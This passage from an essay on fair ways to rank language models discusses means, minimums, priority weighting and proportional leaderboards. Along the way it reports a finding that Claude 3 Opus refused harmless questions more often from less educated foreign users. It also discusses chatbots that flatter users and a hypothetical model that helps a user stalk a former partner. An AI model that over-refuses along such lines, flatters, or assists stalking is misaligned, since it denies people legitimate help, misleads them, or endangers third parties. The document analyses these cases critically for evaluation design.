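Ding and colleagues prove a related result for dividing a budget of human feedback among groups. Maximising the mean can leave one group below its required minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. An evaluator who wants every group to reach a minimum therefore has to require it separately or choose group weights that produce it.

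### Where the choice between A and B turns

In the example, these views differ on how large the minority must be, or how badly A must treat a minority of 20%, before B ranks first. The middle column below varies the minority's size but keeps the mix of utilities within each group the same. In the last column, A gives both minority users the same utility.

| Measure | B ranks first if the minority is larger than | With a minority of 20%, B ranks first if A gives them less than |
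| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 50% | no level is low enough |
| Mean | 27% | no level is low enough |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 19% | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 13% | 26 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 4.5% | 37 |
| Share below a floor of 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Minimum | 0% | 60 |

When the minority is 20% of users, preferring B requires counting a point for them about one and a half times as much as a point for the majority. Many people would accept that weight when the minority scores 15 and the majority scores 89. The required weight rises to seven when the minority is 5% of users, and to about 36 when it is 1%. An evaluator who would still choose B at 1% needs a very strong view about giving priority to the worse off, or a reason to think that what happens to the minority falls below some minimum standard.

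At *p* = −5, already close to the minimum, B ranks first once the minority exceeds about one user in 14,000.

### A place on the list

The more limited principle of proportional representation is that a large group with shared preferences should have some say in the result without controlling all of it. Some cities use voting methods based on this idea when residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Haghtalab and colleagues apply the same idea to leaderboards through local stability.

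A stricter version, *full local stability*, can entitle a group to several places in proportion to its size. Under local stability, one good model in the top five can be enough to satisfy 40% of users, whereas full local stability could entitle them to two. Haghtalab and colleagues leave such stronger guarantees to future work. They also show that, for one well-known guarantee of this kind, knowing every user's favourite from every possible set of *k* models would not be enough to check whether a list of *k* meets it.

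The proportional view suits people who choose for themselves from a list, but under it a group's claim depends on its size, regardless of what is at stake. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to 1% of users, those users would be too few to claim a place on any ordinary leaderboard.

### Users who should not get what they want

A low rating can mean that a model behaved well. Suppose user 10 made five requests, four of them for help with tracking a former partner's movements. Model A refused those four, which user 10 rated 0, and answered the fifth, which user 10 rated 50. The mean is 10, making user 10 the worst-served user. Model B helped with all five requests and averaged 60. A ranking by minimum would favor B for helping a stalker, and it would leave out the former partner's interests because a utility distribution covers only users.

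Few defenders of the average or the minimum would accept this. Harsanyi, for example, gives equal weight to people's "legitimate" needs and interests, which implies that some wishes don't count. The natural remedy is to exclude the harmful requests but still count the user who made them. User 10's utility under A is then 50, and A's worst-served user is user 9.

With this remedy, developers could dismiss any complaint about a refusal as illegitimate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused harmless questions more often when they came from less educated foreign users, and excluding every refused request would hide that pattern. It is safer to have reviewers decide which requests were harmful without knowing who asked or which model refused.

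Flattery makes ratings harder to interpret. Someone who shows a chatbot a hopeless business plan may rate praise highly and an honest answer poorly. Discarding the low rating would go too far, because the honest answer may also have been needlessly rude, and wanting politeness is reasonable. An evaluator can score the accuracy of the criticism separately and let the user judge the tone.

### Outliers and people with other options

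Ranking by the minimum lets one person's score decide the order, and that person may be very unusual. Diaz says one reason so many systems tie at the bottom is that no search system can handle some requests well. If the low score is due to chance, the remedy is more data. If it is real, the person still has a claim to better service, but that claim shouldn't necessarily override everyone else's. Rawls compared representative members of groups, so a worst-group score is closer to his idea than a single user's utility is. The lower-tail mean also limits any one person's influence.

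Another objection is that a badly served user can leave. If users 9 and 10 can open model B in another browser tab, ranking A first does them very little harm. Their low utility under A overstates their loss, which depends on the best alternative they can use. But some users may have no alternative, because their employer chose the model, the others cost too much, or only one works in their language. Users also have to notice that an answer is bad before they switch, and a wrong drug dose is harder to notice than a dull poem.

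An evaluation could ask participants what they would use instead. For an organisation choosing one model for its staff, user 10's score of 10 should count in full. For a public leaderboard whose readers can choose freely, the utility each reader gets from the best model available to them is more relevant, so the proportional view fits better. If every available model fails someone, no ranking will help them much, but developers can still use their scores to see where to improve.

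### Paying users and small groups

A company may feel it owes more to paying users. Diaz accepts that in some commercial settings a group of subscribers deserves much more attention, to keep them from leaving. Librarians' professional codes of ethics, by contrast, often include a principle of equal access. Diaz also cites a proposal, based on Rawls, to judge access to information by how well it works for the worst-served people. A chatbot can be a commercial product and a source of information at once, so both positions have some merit.

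Ding and colleagues use fixed weights to express a person's importance to the application. A tutoring program, for example, might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. A separate parameter, equivalent to *p*, sets how much priority goes to whoever is badly served at the moment. A company that wants to favour subscribers can then state how much extra weight they get, instead of building the preference into a supposedly neutral average.

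Someone who gives near-absolute priority to the worst-served users can't also give subscribers meaningful preference. Suppose the eight majority users in the example are the subscribers. Under the geometric mean, A overtakes B if each subscriber counts about 1.7 times as much as a non-subscriber. The required ratio rises to 5.3 at *p* = −1 and to about 3,500 at *p* = −5. Ding and colleagues prove a general version for their own problem, showing that for any fixed weights, the rule picks the option with the best minimum if *p* is low enough.

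Some evaluators average over groups instead of people so that a large group doesn't dominate. If the majority and the minority each count for half of the score, B wins by 66.9 to 51.9. Each minority user then has four times the weight of each majority user. Splitting a group also increases its influence. If the evaluator divided the majority into four pairs, there would be five groups of two, the average over groups would equal the ordinary mean, and A would win.

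There are sometimes good reasons to give groups equal weight regardless of their size. An international body might want each member country to count the same, much as some federal parliaments give small and large states equal numbers of seats. Without such a reason, the priority view seems fairer, because it gives people extra weight only for being badly served, whatever the size of their group.

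### Taste, access, safety and correct information

The case for protecting the worst-served is much stronger for some kinds of bad service than for others. If user 9 dislikes A's jokes, the harm is small and easy to notice, and asking for fewer jokes may fix it. Harsanyi observes that the fairness of a fish-rich diet to students in a dormitory depends on whether they like fish. Similarly, only user 9 can judge the jokes. But any style will displease somebody, so a floor on satisfaction with style could rule out every model, or leave only a bland one that nobody likes much.

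It is different if user 9 can't use the service at all because it doesn't understand their dialect, or if it gives them the wrong dose of a medicine. Four things make a floor easier to defend in such cases:

- There is a standard that doesn't depend on the user's taste. The dose is right or wrong, so an evaluator can set the floor without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.
- The user often can't detect the failure, and so can't protect themselves by switching models.
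- The harm can be serious and permanent, and it may fall on someone else, such as the user's child. A slightly livelier answer for eight other people is poor compensation.
- One person's correct answer doesn't usually require a wrong answer for anyone else, whereas a single style can't be both brief and detailed.

A floor of this kind also fits better with the idea behind Rawls's caution, that people wouldn't gamble with something basic. It protects users even if they aren't poor or disadvantaged in general. Parfit describes, but sets aside, a view on which urgent needs come first even when the person who has them is well off overall. His example is a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness among the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. On that view, the wealthy lawyer who asks how much medicine to give a sick child has a strong claim to a correct answer but no special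 claim to a witty one.

Many cases involve both taste and access to correct information. Replying in standard English to someone who writes in African American English is mostly a matter of taste, but if the model also gives that person more wrong answers, it is failing to provide correct information. A simpler explanation could be either kind of case, depending on whether it leaves out something the person needed. A single utility score per user combines the two, so an evaluator who wants to set a floor has to measure accuracy and access separately from satisfaction.

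Safety floors can conflict. Refusing more requests helps ensure that no group receives dangerous instructions, but makes it harder to ensure that no group goes without medical information. The philosophical arguments support both floors, but they don't determine how many patients it is acceptable to wrongly refuse in order to stop one poisoner.
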